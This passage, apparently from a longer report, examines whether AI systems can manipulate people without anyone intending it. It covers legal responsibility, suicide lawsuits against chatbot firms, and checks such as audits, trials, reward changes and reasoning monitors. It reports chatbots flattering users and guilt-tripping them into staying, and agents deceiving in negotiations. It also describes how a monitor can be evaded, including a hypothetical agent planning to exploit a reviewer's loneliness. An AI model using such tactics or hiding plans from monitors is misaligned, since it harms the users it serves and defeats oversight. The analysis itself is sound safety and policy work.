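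If Byrnes is right about how people ordinarily think, he may also have explained why the recommender is so puzzling. We look for somebody else's will behind a viewer's behaviour and don't find one, so "manipulation" sounds wrong. That reaction would then be only weak evidence that manipulation requires an intention. Defenders of the requirement would have to rely on their other arguments, for example that an intention explains why manipulation is insulting. Klenk's narrow standard would also be impossible to meet fully, because no consistent definition can fit an inconsistent way of speaking. That would be another reason to ask what we need the concept for.

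### What each choice costs

Using "manipulation" broadly could make it harder to tell whom to blame. Jongepier and Klenk observe that when a person manipulates us, we typically know who did it and roughly how to respond, whereas online manipulation tends to leave people confused, powerless or tired of hearing about it. If every report says that "the algorithm" manipulated its users, readers may forget that someone decided to reward it for watch time. A company under criticism might be happy for people to blame its software instead. Broad use can also be unfair to an honest engineer, because people who hear that her software is manipulative may conclude that she is too.

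If "manipulation" required intent, there would be no good word for what happened to the viewers who hated the videos and kept watching. "Misleading" doesn't fit, because the videos needn't have given them false beliefs, and "harmful" would also apply to a phone that caught fire. The company could truthfully say that nobody had manipulated anyone, and many people would take this to mean that nothing was wrong. It would also have a reason not to study how its recommender worked, since it couldn't intend effects it didn't know about.

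Klenk's *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* distinguishes manipulated behaviour from manipulative behaviour, which allows a compromise. We could call Rosa's staying up manipulated behaviour and leave open whether anyone behaved manipulatively. This would name her complaint without accusing anyone of a bad motive. But for Klenk, behaviour is manipulated only if an injustice explains it, so we would first have to show that the plea wronged her.

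It seems simpler to let "manipulation" cover unintended cases and to say so when it was intended. We already talk about killing this way. We say a driver killed a pedestrian even if it was an accident, and we say "murdered" or "deliberately killed" when we mean something worse. If we reserve "manipulation" for intended cases, we have no equally short way to describe the others. The wide use still needs a condition that excludes the mud on Jane's pavement, such as the one Pepp and colleagues propose, and listeners will probably assume that a person called manipulative meant to manipulate. But "the app manipulated Rosa, although nobody at the firm intended it to" is a clear sentence, and the obvious next question is whether somebody at the firm should have known.

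## Who is responsible when nobody intended to manipulate?

If Theo's plea manipulated Rosa without anyone at the firm intending it, the firm could blame the software. Pepp and colleagues, in their piece for Cardiff University, and Carroll and colleagues reject this excuse. A man who leaves his gate open can't blame his dog for biting someone, even if he didn't want it to bite anyone. A firm that releases a chatbot without taking precautions is in a similar position.

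This is a good reply when the company neglected a precaution it could have taken. It is less clear what to say about a company that was careful and still didn't foresee what its system would learn.

### Is there a gap in responsibility?

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" for a problem with machines that learn. We usually hold a machine's makers or operators responsible for what it does because they can predict and control it. Matthias argued that nobody can fully predict what a learning machine will do, so it isn't fair to hold them responsible for it. We can't hold the machine responsible either, if Keshet is right that a chatbot doesn't stand by what it writes.

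Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, a 2026 legal article, reply that people can be guilty even of crimes without having foreseen the exact harm. It is often enough that they knew they were taking a serious risk. A dog's owner can be responsible for a bite without having predicted which visitor the dog would bite. Developers likewise know that their systems sometimes behave unexpectedly, and they choose to release them anyway.

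This is convincing when the surprise is of a familiar kind. Anyone could have guessed that people give a thumbs-up to compliments, even if nobody could have listed the compliments a chatbot would learn to give. If a system does something that no reasonable person would have expected, there may be nobody to blame, as when a tree that looked healthy falls on a car. That isn't necessarily a problem for our idea of responsibility, but we still have to decide who should pay for the damage.

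The "problem of many hands", the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contribute, would exist even if chatbots were perfectly predictable. One team collects the ratings, another trains the model, a third tests it and a manager approves the release. Each may reasonably expect someone else to catch any problem. The OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users, for instance, combined several changes that had each looked beneficial.

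One answer is to hold the company as a whole responsible. As Gervais and Nay explain, American courts can convict a company by attributing an employee's state of mind to it, or by adding together what several employees knew. If one team at Rosa's app knew about the effect of clingy characters and another about the late-night conversations, a court could say that the company knew both. But that wouldn't show that anyone had connected the two and decided to ignore the danger. The case for negligence would be stronger, because a careful company would have made sure the teams talked to each other.

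### Blame without intent

The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, distinguishes four levels of culpability. Suppose a firm's chatbot flatters people into bad decisions. Roughly, the firm could be at fault in any of these ways:

- Purpose: it wants people to make those decisions.
- Knowledge: it doesn't want this but is practically certain that it will happen.
- Recklessness: it is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and goes ahead anyway.
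- Negligence: it isn't aware of the risk but should be.

A firm might try to avoid the first three by not finding out what its chatbot does. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, however, courts can treat someone as knowing a fact if he was aware that it was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. A firm that cancelled a test because its engineers expected embarrassing results would have a weak defence, while one that never thought of running the test might only be negligent.

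Baron also uses the word "recklessness", but she means too little concern for whether one is treating another person with respect. Someone can be reckless in her sense without being aware of any particular danger, so a firm can meet her condition for manipulation without being reckless in the legal sense.

Strict liability requires no fault. In American law, someone who keeps a tiger generally has to pay for the injuries it causes, however strong the cage was, and so does someone who keeps a dog they know is unusually dangerous. Gervais and Nay think proving negligence will often be unrealistic when a system is opaque and millions of people use it. Their suggestions include compulsory insurance and shared compensation funds. It also seems fair for a firm that profits from all of its system's conversations to pay for the few that go badly wrong.

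But even under strict liability, someone suing would still have to show that the chatbot caused the harm. Priya might have quit her job to open her candle shop whatever it told her. Product liability, which lawyers often describe as strict, also tends to involve something like fault when the complaint is about a product's design. Under a leading statement of the American rules, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Someone suing over flattery would therefore have to argue about what the firm could have foreseen and what else it could have built.

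### How a firm's position changes

Imagine that the maker of the thumbs-up chatbot is the first firm to train a model on users' ratings. It wants to know which answers are useful, and it tests the chatbot for false and dangerous statements but doesn't think of flattery. One could reasonably call this an honest mistake, though perhaps the firm should have thought of it, since shopkeepers have known for centuries that customers like praise.

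A firm that did the same today would have a much worse excuse, because Williams and colleagues published their experiments with simulated ratings in 2024 and OpenAI publicly withdrew its flattering update in 2025. Gervais and Nay expect that as such evidence accumulates, judges will increasingly treat releases in high-risk areas as possible recklessness and keep negligence for risks not yet documented. If they mean that published research is enough to establish recklessness, they go too far, because recklessness requires that the firm actually knew of the risk, and published research shows only that it should have known.

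Now suppose the firm tests a new version on a thousand business plans, half of them terrible. The old version praised 20 per cent of the terrible plans and the new one praises 60 per cent. The firm can no longer say it was unaware of the problem. Whether releasing the new version would be reckless depends on how people use it. If they mostly ask about poems, the risk may not count as substantial. If many of them ask whether to leave their jobs or stop taking medicine, the firm would need a very good reason to release it, and user approval would not be enough.

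Suppose the firm goes ahead. Some months later, its staff read complaints from people who gave up jobs on the chatbot's advice. They also find that flattered users renew their subscriptions more often, and the firm decides to change nothing. American courts can treat a harm as intentional if the defendant was substantially certain that it would result. Since the firm now knows what is happening, one might conclude that it intends the harm.

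That conclusion is too quick, because being certain that somebody will suffer is different from being certain that Priya will. A company that builds a long enough bridge can be almost certain that some worker will get hurt, and we don't say that it intended the injury. But the bridge company gains nothing from injuries, while the chatbot's maker gains subscriptions from flattery. We can apply to the chatbot's maker the test that Ward and colleagues use for AI systems. If the firm would remove the flattery as soon as subscriptions no longer depended on it, then it is using the flattery to get them, and so it intends the flattery even if it doesn't intend anyone to resign.

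Profit matters here as evidence of why the firm left the chatbot running. Profit earned before the firm knew about the problem would be weaker evidence, though one could still argue that the firm should give some of it back.

### Do commercial designers have a manipulative state of mind?

Nys and Engelen (2022), in *Commercial Online Choice Architecture*, argue that we can hold a firm responsible even if it hasn't ignored its test results. Choice architecture is the way choices are presented to people, such as the order of items on a page. Companies use a lot of psychological knowledge to arrange their websites and apps to make money. Nys and Engelen treat the software as a tool, like an advertiser's billboard, so they don't need to ask whether it has intentions of its own.

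They say manipulation is objectionable because somebody plays on people's hunches for her own purposes, and they think that looking only at the methods of influence leads to mistakes. Yawning makes other people yawn without engaging their reason, but someone who yawns isn't manipulating anybody. People also choose whom to marry partly on hunches, and we respect those choices. If manipulation were objectionable because it makes decisions less rational, we would have to object to many ordinary decisions too.

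Nys and Engelen think commercial designers have the state of mind Baron describes, because these designers aim at sales and care too little whether users decide freely. The owner of a gambling site can foresee that its design will draw in some people who are trying to stop gambling, even if the owner only wants to sell bets and has no wish to weaken anyone's self-control. Nys and Engelen also think a design can show more about a company's attitude towards users than its statements do. If a site wears people out until they give in, its owner can't plausibly claim to care whether they decide freely.

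Even a fitness app that helps people exercise as much as they want may show this attitude. In their view, the company helps its users only because doing so is profitable, so its respect for users' choices is superficial.

Pepp and colleagues object to tracing manipulation back to a system's makers when the makers never intended it. The objection is weaker for the company behind the Instagram recommender, which wanted people to keep watching, than for the first firm to use thumbs-up ratings, which only wanted to find out which answers were useful. Graff, too, doubts that a general aim of making money shows an intention to manipulate.

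Nys and Engelen quote Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the self-interest of the butcher, the brewer and the baker. A baker who would stop making good bread if it stopped paying is as indifferent as the company behind the fitness app, but he isn't manipulating his customers. Nys and Engelen can reply that manipulators also use sneaky, non-rational methods, which the baker doesn't unless he blows the smell of bread into the street. That seems right, but it means the commercial motive explains less than they suggest. Most sellers have one, so we need to look at a firm's methods and what it knew about them.

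### Risky agents without intentions

Many laws apply only to people who had a particular state of mind. A salesman usually commits fraud only if he knows that what he says is false, or doesn't care whether it is true. If software has no states of mind, a firm might escape liability for the same false statements by replacing its salesmen with chatbots.

The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin offer a way round this in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). As Gervais and Nay quote them, AI programs are like agents that have no intentions but "create risks of harm to people". Lawmakers and courts can deal with such agents in two basic ways. They can ascribe an intention to the agent, whatever is going on inside it, or they can hold someone to an objective standard of behaviour, usually what a reasonable person would have done.

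Under an objective standard, a court could ask whether the firm took reasonable care to stop its chatbot from misleading or pressuring customers. It would look at the firm's tests, the complaints it received and the cheaper or safer designs available to it. It would not have to find that the model intended anything. But courts have little experience of what counts as reasonable here. Engineers broadly agree on how strong a bridge should be, but there is no comparable agreement on how much a chatbot may praise a business plan.

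Gervais and Nay make more use of the first option. They argue that legal intent has never depended simply on what was in someone's mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, an American case from 1954, a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court held him to the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably seemed serious. Courts also attribute intentions to companies, which have no minds. So courts could treat a chatbot's behaviour as intentional for a particular legal purpose without deciding that it has a mind or making it a legal person. The humans and companies behind it would be responsible, much as employers are for what their employees do at work.

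Gervais and Nay would have courts consider five factors:

- how much the system does on its own initiative
- whether it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles
- whether its design leads people to rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- where the firm uses it, for instance with children or in healthcare

To show that AI systems can be persistent, researchers asked an agent to build a web server and sabotaged the job with missing software, blocked files and other faults. In 50 trials, the agent never switched goals and hardly ever just repeated a failed command. Courts often infer a purpose from this kind of behaviour in people. In a second experiment, agents that negotiated with each other sometimes used deception.

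The server experiment is little help in understanding unplanned manipulation, because the researchers had told the agent what to achieve, whereas no one told the thumbs-up chatbot to flatter people. The results are more useful as evidence of what firms should expect. For example, a company that tells an agent to get the best possible price can't be very surprised if the agent bluffs.

The last two factors are also odd signs of intention. Being unable to explain a reply doesn't make it more purposeful, and a guilt trip is no more deliberate when the user is a child. The factors are good reasons to make the firm show it was careful, or to expect more care from it. But a court could do both under an objective standard without mentioning the system's intentions.

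Gervais and Nay answer that if courts treat a system's behaviour as legally meaningless, everyone involved can blame its autonomy. Negligence law can also block that excuse. Ascribing intentions to systems would make the most difference where a law requires intent, as with fraud, but it could also be unfair there, because a firm that had taken every reasonable precaution might be treated in law as a fraudster. Gervais and Nay partly avoid this problem. In criminal law, they would not transfer a system's supposed intent to people, and would punish people only for their own choices, such as recklessly releasing a dangerous system.

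### What families have alleged in court

Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had spent a lot of time talking to a chatbot on its app. According to Gervais and Nay, she alleged that the defendants had built a system that encouraged long, emotionally dependent conversations, that the danger to vulnerable users was foreseeable, and that the safeguards were inadequate, but not that the chatbot intended to harm him. Fortune (2026) lists negligence, product liability and deceptive trade practices among the claims in this and related cases.

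In 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed Garcia's case to proceed. At that stage, a judge decides only whether the claims could succeed if the allegations were true. Gervais and Nay warn against reading too much into the ruling, though some of their footnotes describe the court as "finding" that the app's design fostered dependence, an allegation that no trial tested. The Daily Record's *Google and chatbot start-up Character move to settle teen suicide lawsuits* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and that Judge Anne Conway dismissed the case. The parties had 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. The filings contained no admission of liability.

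Matthew and Maria Raine are suing OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who died by suicide in April 2025. In CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death*, they describe ChatGPT as agreeable and sycophantic, and say it won his trust by seeming human and encouraged him over several months. OpenAI has denied responsibility in court filings and says it has since trained ChatGPT to respond better to people who may harm themselves.

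Maria Raine says that the chatbot "knew he was suicidal with a plan". Even if the conversations contained everything she describes, that would not show that OpenAI knew. If an employee had read the messages, a court might well attribute the employee's knowledge to the company. But a chatbot isn't an employee, and its developer may have nobody reading a given conversation. The Raines could argue that courts should attribute the chatbot's information to OpenAI anyway, and Gervais and Nay's approach would matter most for that argument. They could also argue that OpenAI knew, or should have known, how its chatbot responded to people in Adam's state.

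Other families make related claims. Lawsuits filed in October 2026 allege "psychological manipulation by ChatGPT" alongside negligence and product liability, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, died after allegedly following ChatGPT's plan to come off her medication, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports. Her parents point out that OpenAI's rules don't let users override its ban on reproducing copyrighted text, and argue that the company therefore "knew how to build the guardrail" she needed. If true, this would help show that a safer design was possible, but not that OpenAI knew the existing design was dangerous.

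By December 2026, OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The families did not yet know whether courts could hold the company legally responsible.

### Developer and deployer

Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. When several parties contribute to a system, Gervais and Nay would assign responsibility according to what each controls. Developers choose the training data and what to reward, while deployers choose the setting, the safeguards and who can use the product.

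If Theo pleads with Rosa because the deployer's instructions describe him as clingy, the deployer is obviously to blame. If every character pleads, the developer's training is probably at fault. But a deployer that retrains the model on its own users' ratings has taken over part of the developer's job, and should be held responsible for what the model learns from those ratings.

Often the developer and the deployer will both be at fault. Suppose the developer's tests show that clingy characters become manipulative in long conversations, but it doesn't warn its customers. The deployer can see that lonely users are staying up until three in the morning and does nothing. Either could have prevented the harm, so neither is less to blame because the other also failed to act. A small deployer can't inspect the model's training, and what it should have known depends partly on what the developer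 told it. But it could at least have tested Theo by saying goodnight and reading his reply.

Gervais and Nay add that users decide whether and how to rely on a chatbot. Rosa is an adult and could have closed the app, but this is a weaker defence for the firm because it gave her a companion that makes leaving difficult. It would be a very poor defence if she were fourteen.

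## Should safeguards target effects, incentives or intentions?

A firm that wants to take reasonable care can check how its chatbot affects people, what its training rewards, or what the model is aiming at. These checks find different problems, and the firm can do them at different times. Engineers can examine a reward before training starts, but they can observe the effect on people only once people use the system.

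### Trials with people

The most direct way to measure an effect is a trial. In the ideal trial Tarsney describes, researchers would compare what people believe and choose, before and after reading an AI's output, with what they endorse under his semi-ideal conditions. But he estimates that testing even one model this way would take thousands of hours of human work. Firms can also cheaply retrain a model for a particular use, such as a political campaign, and each new version would need its own trial.

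Google DeepMind has run simpler trials. When it released Gemini 3 Pro in 2025, it published results on harmful manipulation, and in 2026 it added figures for how often the model used manipulative techniques. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* gives the full account, covering nine studies with 10,101 participants. People rated their view on a question about public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100, then either discussed it with the model for at least five exchanges or read information cards. Both the model and the cards favoured one side. Participants then rated their view again and decided whether to act on it, which in one task involved money.

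The model could change people's beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative techniques didn't consistently predict how well it succeeded. A firm that only counts guilt trips therefore can't tell how much they affect people. Measuring only changes of mind would also pick up the effects of good arguments, which is why the researchers call their measure of success "persuasive" rather than "manipulative". They also cite earlier experiments in which the amount of factual information in a model's replies was a main reason people found it persuasive.

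These trials are better suited to studying deliberate misuse than unplanned manipulation, because the researchers gave the model a hidden goal in every conversation. They also told it to use particular manipulative techniques in one group and not to deceive anyone in the other. Nobody gave the thumbs-up chatbot a hidden goal. To measure the effect of its flattery, the firm would have to keep its ordinary instructions and compare the decisions people make after talking to it with those they make after talking to an earlier version.

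Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have also mentioned manipulation or related problems in documents about their models. Many tests developed outside these companies measure only what a model writes. DarkBench, for example, checks replies to single messages for flattery and attempts to keep users talking. Such tests are easy to repeat, but they involve no real users, so they can't measure how the replies affect people.

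### Audits of transcripts

A more thorough way to study what a model writes is to audit whole conversations. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft software that does this. One language model plays a user and talks to the system under test, and another judges the transcript against written criteria. When the researchers tested for deception, they considered counting only strategic falsehoods, but a transcript doesn't reveal what a system intended. They therefore check whether the system conveyed something beyond the facts supplied for the test, and whether correcting it would matter to the user's decision.

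One criterion is "unjustified agreement", which means treating something the user says or hopes as settled when the supplied facts don't support it. If the facts for a test about Priya's candle shop include high rents and few customers, a reply assuring her that the shop will make money would fail. But "What an inspired idea!" may not make any claim that the rents could contradict, and in a real conversation nobody supplies the facts. The audit also excludes clearly signalled role-play, so Theo's plea to Rosa would probably pass. Auditing manipulation as well as deception would require different criteria.

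The result also depends heavily on the judge. Claude Opus 4.7 found no violation in 80 per cent of 120 conversations with GPT-5.5, while Grok 4.3 found none in 95 per cent of them. GPT-5.5 judged its own conversations almost as strictly as Opus did, passing 82 per cent, but the two judges disagreed about 26 of them. When Opus was tested, GPT-5.5 passed 64 per cent of its conversations, while Opus itself passed 97 per cent. A firm could therefore improve its score a great deal by choosing a different judge.

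Adding criteria can also make more honest conversations fail, because a conversation fails if it is judged to violate any of them. Suppose that, for each criterion, a judge wrongly finds a violation in 2 per cent of honest conversations, and that these errors are independent. With ten criteria, about 18 per cent of honest conversations would fail (1 − 0.98¹⁰), compared with 2 per cent for a single criterion.

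An audit is most useful for comparing versions of a system under the same judge and criteria. Fogliato and colleagues reran their baseline conversations three times and got pass rates between 82 and 87 per cent, so a change of a few points may be random variation. They recommend trusting a difference between systems only if it is large compared with the variation across reasonable judges and settings. If the share of terrible business plans a system praised rose from 20 to 60 per cent, the change would be hard to dismiss as noise.

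### Notes and labels

Tarsney would also have AI systems do much of the checking after release. A "defensive system" would read what other systems write and add notes with information the reader needs, such as how often new candle shops close. Its developers could reward it for notes that lead people to the conclusions others reached after a long investigation. The system could also track which models and organisations regularly mislead people. Governments could require such notes, companies could agree to attach them, or a charity could offer them through a browser plug-in.

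To make this easier, Tarsney proposes "extreme transparency". Anything an AI system writes would carry a record of the exact model version, the prompt and the full unedited output, perhaps through a QR code. AI companies could check that information against their own records of what their models wrote. The proposal would be much harder to enforce once many people could run powerful models themselves.

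Rosa could learn from the prompt that the company had described Theo as clingy. Priya would learn less from hers, because the chatbot's flattery came from training rather than an instruction, and none of these records describes the training. A defensive system might still detect the flattery by comparing many replies from the same version of the model.

Tarsney wants to add information rather than ban persuasion, so that people can make up their own minds. This works best when the problem is a lack of information. But Rosa already knows that Theo is made up, and a note saying that he doesn't wait for her might not get her to bed any sooner. The defensive system would also have to be accurate, and Tarsney accepts that developers must solve hallucination first.

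Tarsney thinks defensive systems could help even against AI agents more capable than they are, because it is usually easier to lead people towards what they would believe on reflection than away from it, and because liars have to keep their stories consistent. Developers could also let the defensive system inspect the agent while telling the agent as little as possible about the defensive system. They could stage thousands of opportunities for deception and wipe the agent's memory after each one. Tarsney concedes that a dangerous agent might need to deceive people only once or twice. Liars' need to stay consistent also doesn't help much against guilt trips, which needn't involve a story.

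### Changing what training rewards

Trials and audits detect manipulation that a system has already learned. A firm could instead try to stop training from rewarding manipulation, for instance by giving user approval less weight or no longer counting what people watch later. Training on immediate responses alone can still reward flattery, which pleases a chatbot's user before she rates it. A company can also bring back the incentive to influence later behavior by keeping whichever version of the system earns the most over a month.

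Carroll and colleagues distinguish removing an incentive from hiding it. Engineers can remove an incentive by limiting what a system can do or, perhaps, by heavily penalising its influence on people. They can hide an incentive by training the system as if its actions had no effect on some part of the user. Another suggestion is to ask people how much time they would like to spend on a platform next month and have the recommender take the answer into account. But a company that makes money from viewing has a reason to ignore people who want to watch less.

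Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, work out a way to hide incentives. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do damage by deliberately influencing it. Someone's political beliefs are an example. The system may still affect delicate things, but it gets no credit for rewards that it earns by affecting them. To score an action *a*, engineers estimate how the delicate part *Z* would have turned out after some default action *ā*, and calculate the reward *U* as if it had turned out that way:

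score of *a* = *U*(*a*, *Z* after *ā*)

In the example of the two-step recommender, an incendiary video got 8 minutes of viewing at once and, because it left the viewer agitated, 15 minutes later. A neutral video got 10 minutes each time. Suppose we treat her mood as delicate and the neutral video as the default. The incendiary video now scores 18, its initial 8 minutes plus the 10 she would have watched later if she had stayed calm. The neutral video scores 20, so training favours it even though later viewing still counts.

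Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in the simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues had built. Readers' interests changed less than under ordinary training, and the recommender predicted their clicks about as accurately. Their interests still changed because the simulated readers grew fonder of whatever they saw, even when the recommendations were random. Removing an incentive doesn't remove side effects, and in real life the posts someone finds most interesting might also radicalise him. The method is safe only if influence that isn't aimed at the delicate part does little damage, which Farquhar and colleagues say is hard to prove.

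The method would also be difficult to use with the flattering chatbot, because engineers would have to estimate how Priya would have rated the praise if it hadn't pleased her, and nobody can observe that directly. It wouldn't help if the firm used a reward model that had already learned to favour flattery.

### The cost for tutors

Removing a system's incentive to change people's beliefs could make a maths-tutoring program useless. Suppose the program is rewarded for a student's test score, which is now 50. One exercise would raise it to 70 and another to 55. If her beliefs are treated as delicate, and the program is scored as though she had done no exercise, both exercises earn the program a score of 50, and it has no reason to choose the one that teaches her more.

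An AI tutor's developers could let it influence a student's beliefs about fractions but treat her self-confidence as a more sensitive matter. But students who lose confidence often learn less, so a good tutor will sometimes try to encourage them. People also ask for help with motivation. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that many willingly use persuasive services to lose weight or learn a skill.

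Consent helps to distinguish acceptable influence from manipulation. A student who signs up for a maths app has agreed to let it change what she thinks about fractions, but not to let it make her feel stupid whenever she closes it. Someone still has to decide which changes people have agreed to, and a firm can't avoid that ethical decision by choosing a better training method.

### Reading a model's reasoning

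A check for intentions could catch a plan before it affected anyone. Suppose an agent needs a programmer to approve its code, and it writes in its reasoning that he seems lonely and that a show of friendship might make him less careful. A monitor that reads this reasoning could block the agent's friendly message before he sees it.

Knowing what a system aims to do would also help researchers decide what else to test, since an audit covers only the situations that somebody thought to include. Even Tarsney, who defines manipulation without referring to mental states, accepts that a system that intends to deceive people might do so in a wider range of circumstances than one that deceives them unintentionally.

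A monitor that looks for plans will miss manipulation that doesn't involve one. A chatbot may flatter people out of a learned habit, or copy a guilt trip from a novel, without planning to manipulate anyone. A chatbot's written reasoning can also mislead the monitor. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained mostly argued that their harmful advice was good for the user, so a monitor looking for admissions of bad intent would have missed most of it.

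A model's reasoning could also become harder to monitor if developers trained the model on the monitor's verdicts. Penalising the model whenever the monitor detects a manipulative plan rewards reasoning without such plans, but it equally rewards plans that the monitor can't detect. It would be safer to use the monitor to block messages and start investigations, and to keep its verdicts out of training.

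Researchers can examine a model's internal states instead of relying on what it writes. But they would need an agreed way to tell which states amount to an intention to manipulate, and Carroll and colleagues found none in 2023.

### What does the EU's AI Act prohibit?

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited some manipulative uses of AI. It sets several conditions, all of which must hold:

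1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
2. The techniques have the objective, or the effect, of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. Someone therefore takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or to others.

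Intention may still matter under this wording, because "the objective, or the effect" applies to the distortion of behaviour, while "purposefully" applies to the techniques. The chatbot's maker could argue that unplanned flattery isn't a purposeful technique, whatever its effect.

Recital 29, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, only partly answers this argument. Under the recital, a firm needn't have intended significant harm. But someone can intend to manipulate people without intending to harm them, so the recital still leaves room for requiring an intention to manipulate. It also makes an allowance for distortion caused by factors outside the system that the firm could not control. That would hardly help the chatbot's maker, because the flattery came from the way it trained the chatbot.

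The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the AI Act's ban on manipulation don't treat intent as necessary, and they cover systems that learn manipulative techniques without their makers intending it. This reading is more sensible, because if the ban required intent, the word "effect" would add very little to its coverage of manipulative techniques. But the guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on how to interpret the law.

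The harm threshold probably excludes more of the chatbot's flattery than the word "purposefully" does. Praise for a bad poem rarely does anyone significant harm. Priya's case is stronger because she gave up her salary and may lose her savings. The recital mentions financial interests as well as physical and psychological health, and it includes harms that build up over time. A regulator would still have to show that the flattery impaired her decision and that she wouldn't have resigned anyway.

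Trials can't easily supply this evidence. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Google DeepMind researchers explain that they had to measure outcomes well short of significant harm, because causing participants real harm would be unethical. A regulator would have to reason from small effects in a laboratory to large ones outside it, or wait for complaints.

*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) proposed using incentives, intent and covertness to identify purposefully manipulative techniques. The aim was to make the prohibition more precise after the European Parliament adopted its amendments in June 2023, but before the Act was final. Roughly, a technique would qualify if the system was rewarded for using it, used it to pursue an outcome, and left people largely unaware of how it was trying to change them. Intent here means the system's intent,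 judged by its behaviour, so a technique could qualify even if nobody at the firm planned it.

This proposal would answer the argument about "purposefully", but it would make the prohibition easier to escape. A regulator would have to prove that the system had an aim, and there is no agreed way to measure one. The chatbot's praise is also visible, even if Priya doesn't know why she is getting it. Franklin and colleagues mention that guilt trips are a problem for tying manipulation closely to covertness. Incentives and intent would be more useful as evidence than as requirements. For example, a firm that knew its ratings rewarded flattery would have difficulty claiming that the flattery was accidental.

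Another of their proposals is more helpful. They wanted the Act to protect people's preferences as well as their behaviour, because a system might change what someone wants long before she acts on it. A chatbot could make Priya more ambitious and less cautious over a year before she mentioned candles.

### Checking the flattering chatbot

The thumbs-up chatbot's maker could use all of these checks:

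| Check | What it would probably find | How it could miss the flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the reward before training | Pleasing users raises the score | The model already flattered people before this training |
| Audit transcripts of old and new versions | More praise for bad plans | The simulated users aren't the kind who get the most flattery |
| Run a trial with people | More people say they would resign | It lasts an afternoon, and nobody really resigns |
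| Monitor the model's reasoning | Perhaps nothing | The flattery is a habit, not a plan |

Some of these checks can catch problems that others miss. If the model learned to flatter people from its training text, examining the reward won't explain the flattery, but an audit can still find it. If the model flatters only a few susceptible users, an audit with ordinary users may find nothing, as happened when Williams and colleagues ran standard tests on a chatbot trained with users of whom 2 per cent were gameable. By examining the reward, the firm would at least learn that it should look for such users. Monitoring adds the least here, though it would be more useful for an agent that adapts its tactics to each person.

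A deployer can also make good results out of date by retraining the chatbot on its own users' ratings. This changes both the reward and the model, so the deployer needs to repeat the checks.

Even careful use of every check could miss slow influence. Suppose a chatbot has picked up a warm, admiring manner from novels, and its maker never trains it on ratings. Over a year, some people who live alone come to trust it more than their friends and stop asking anyone else for advice. Training didn't reward this, no single conversation looks bad, and the model's reasoning contains no plan. To detect the influence, researchers would have to follow these people for months and compare them with similar people who didn't use the chatbot. As Carroll and colleagues point out, long studies are expensive, and companies have little reason to let outsiders study their products.
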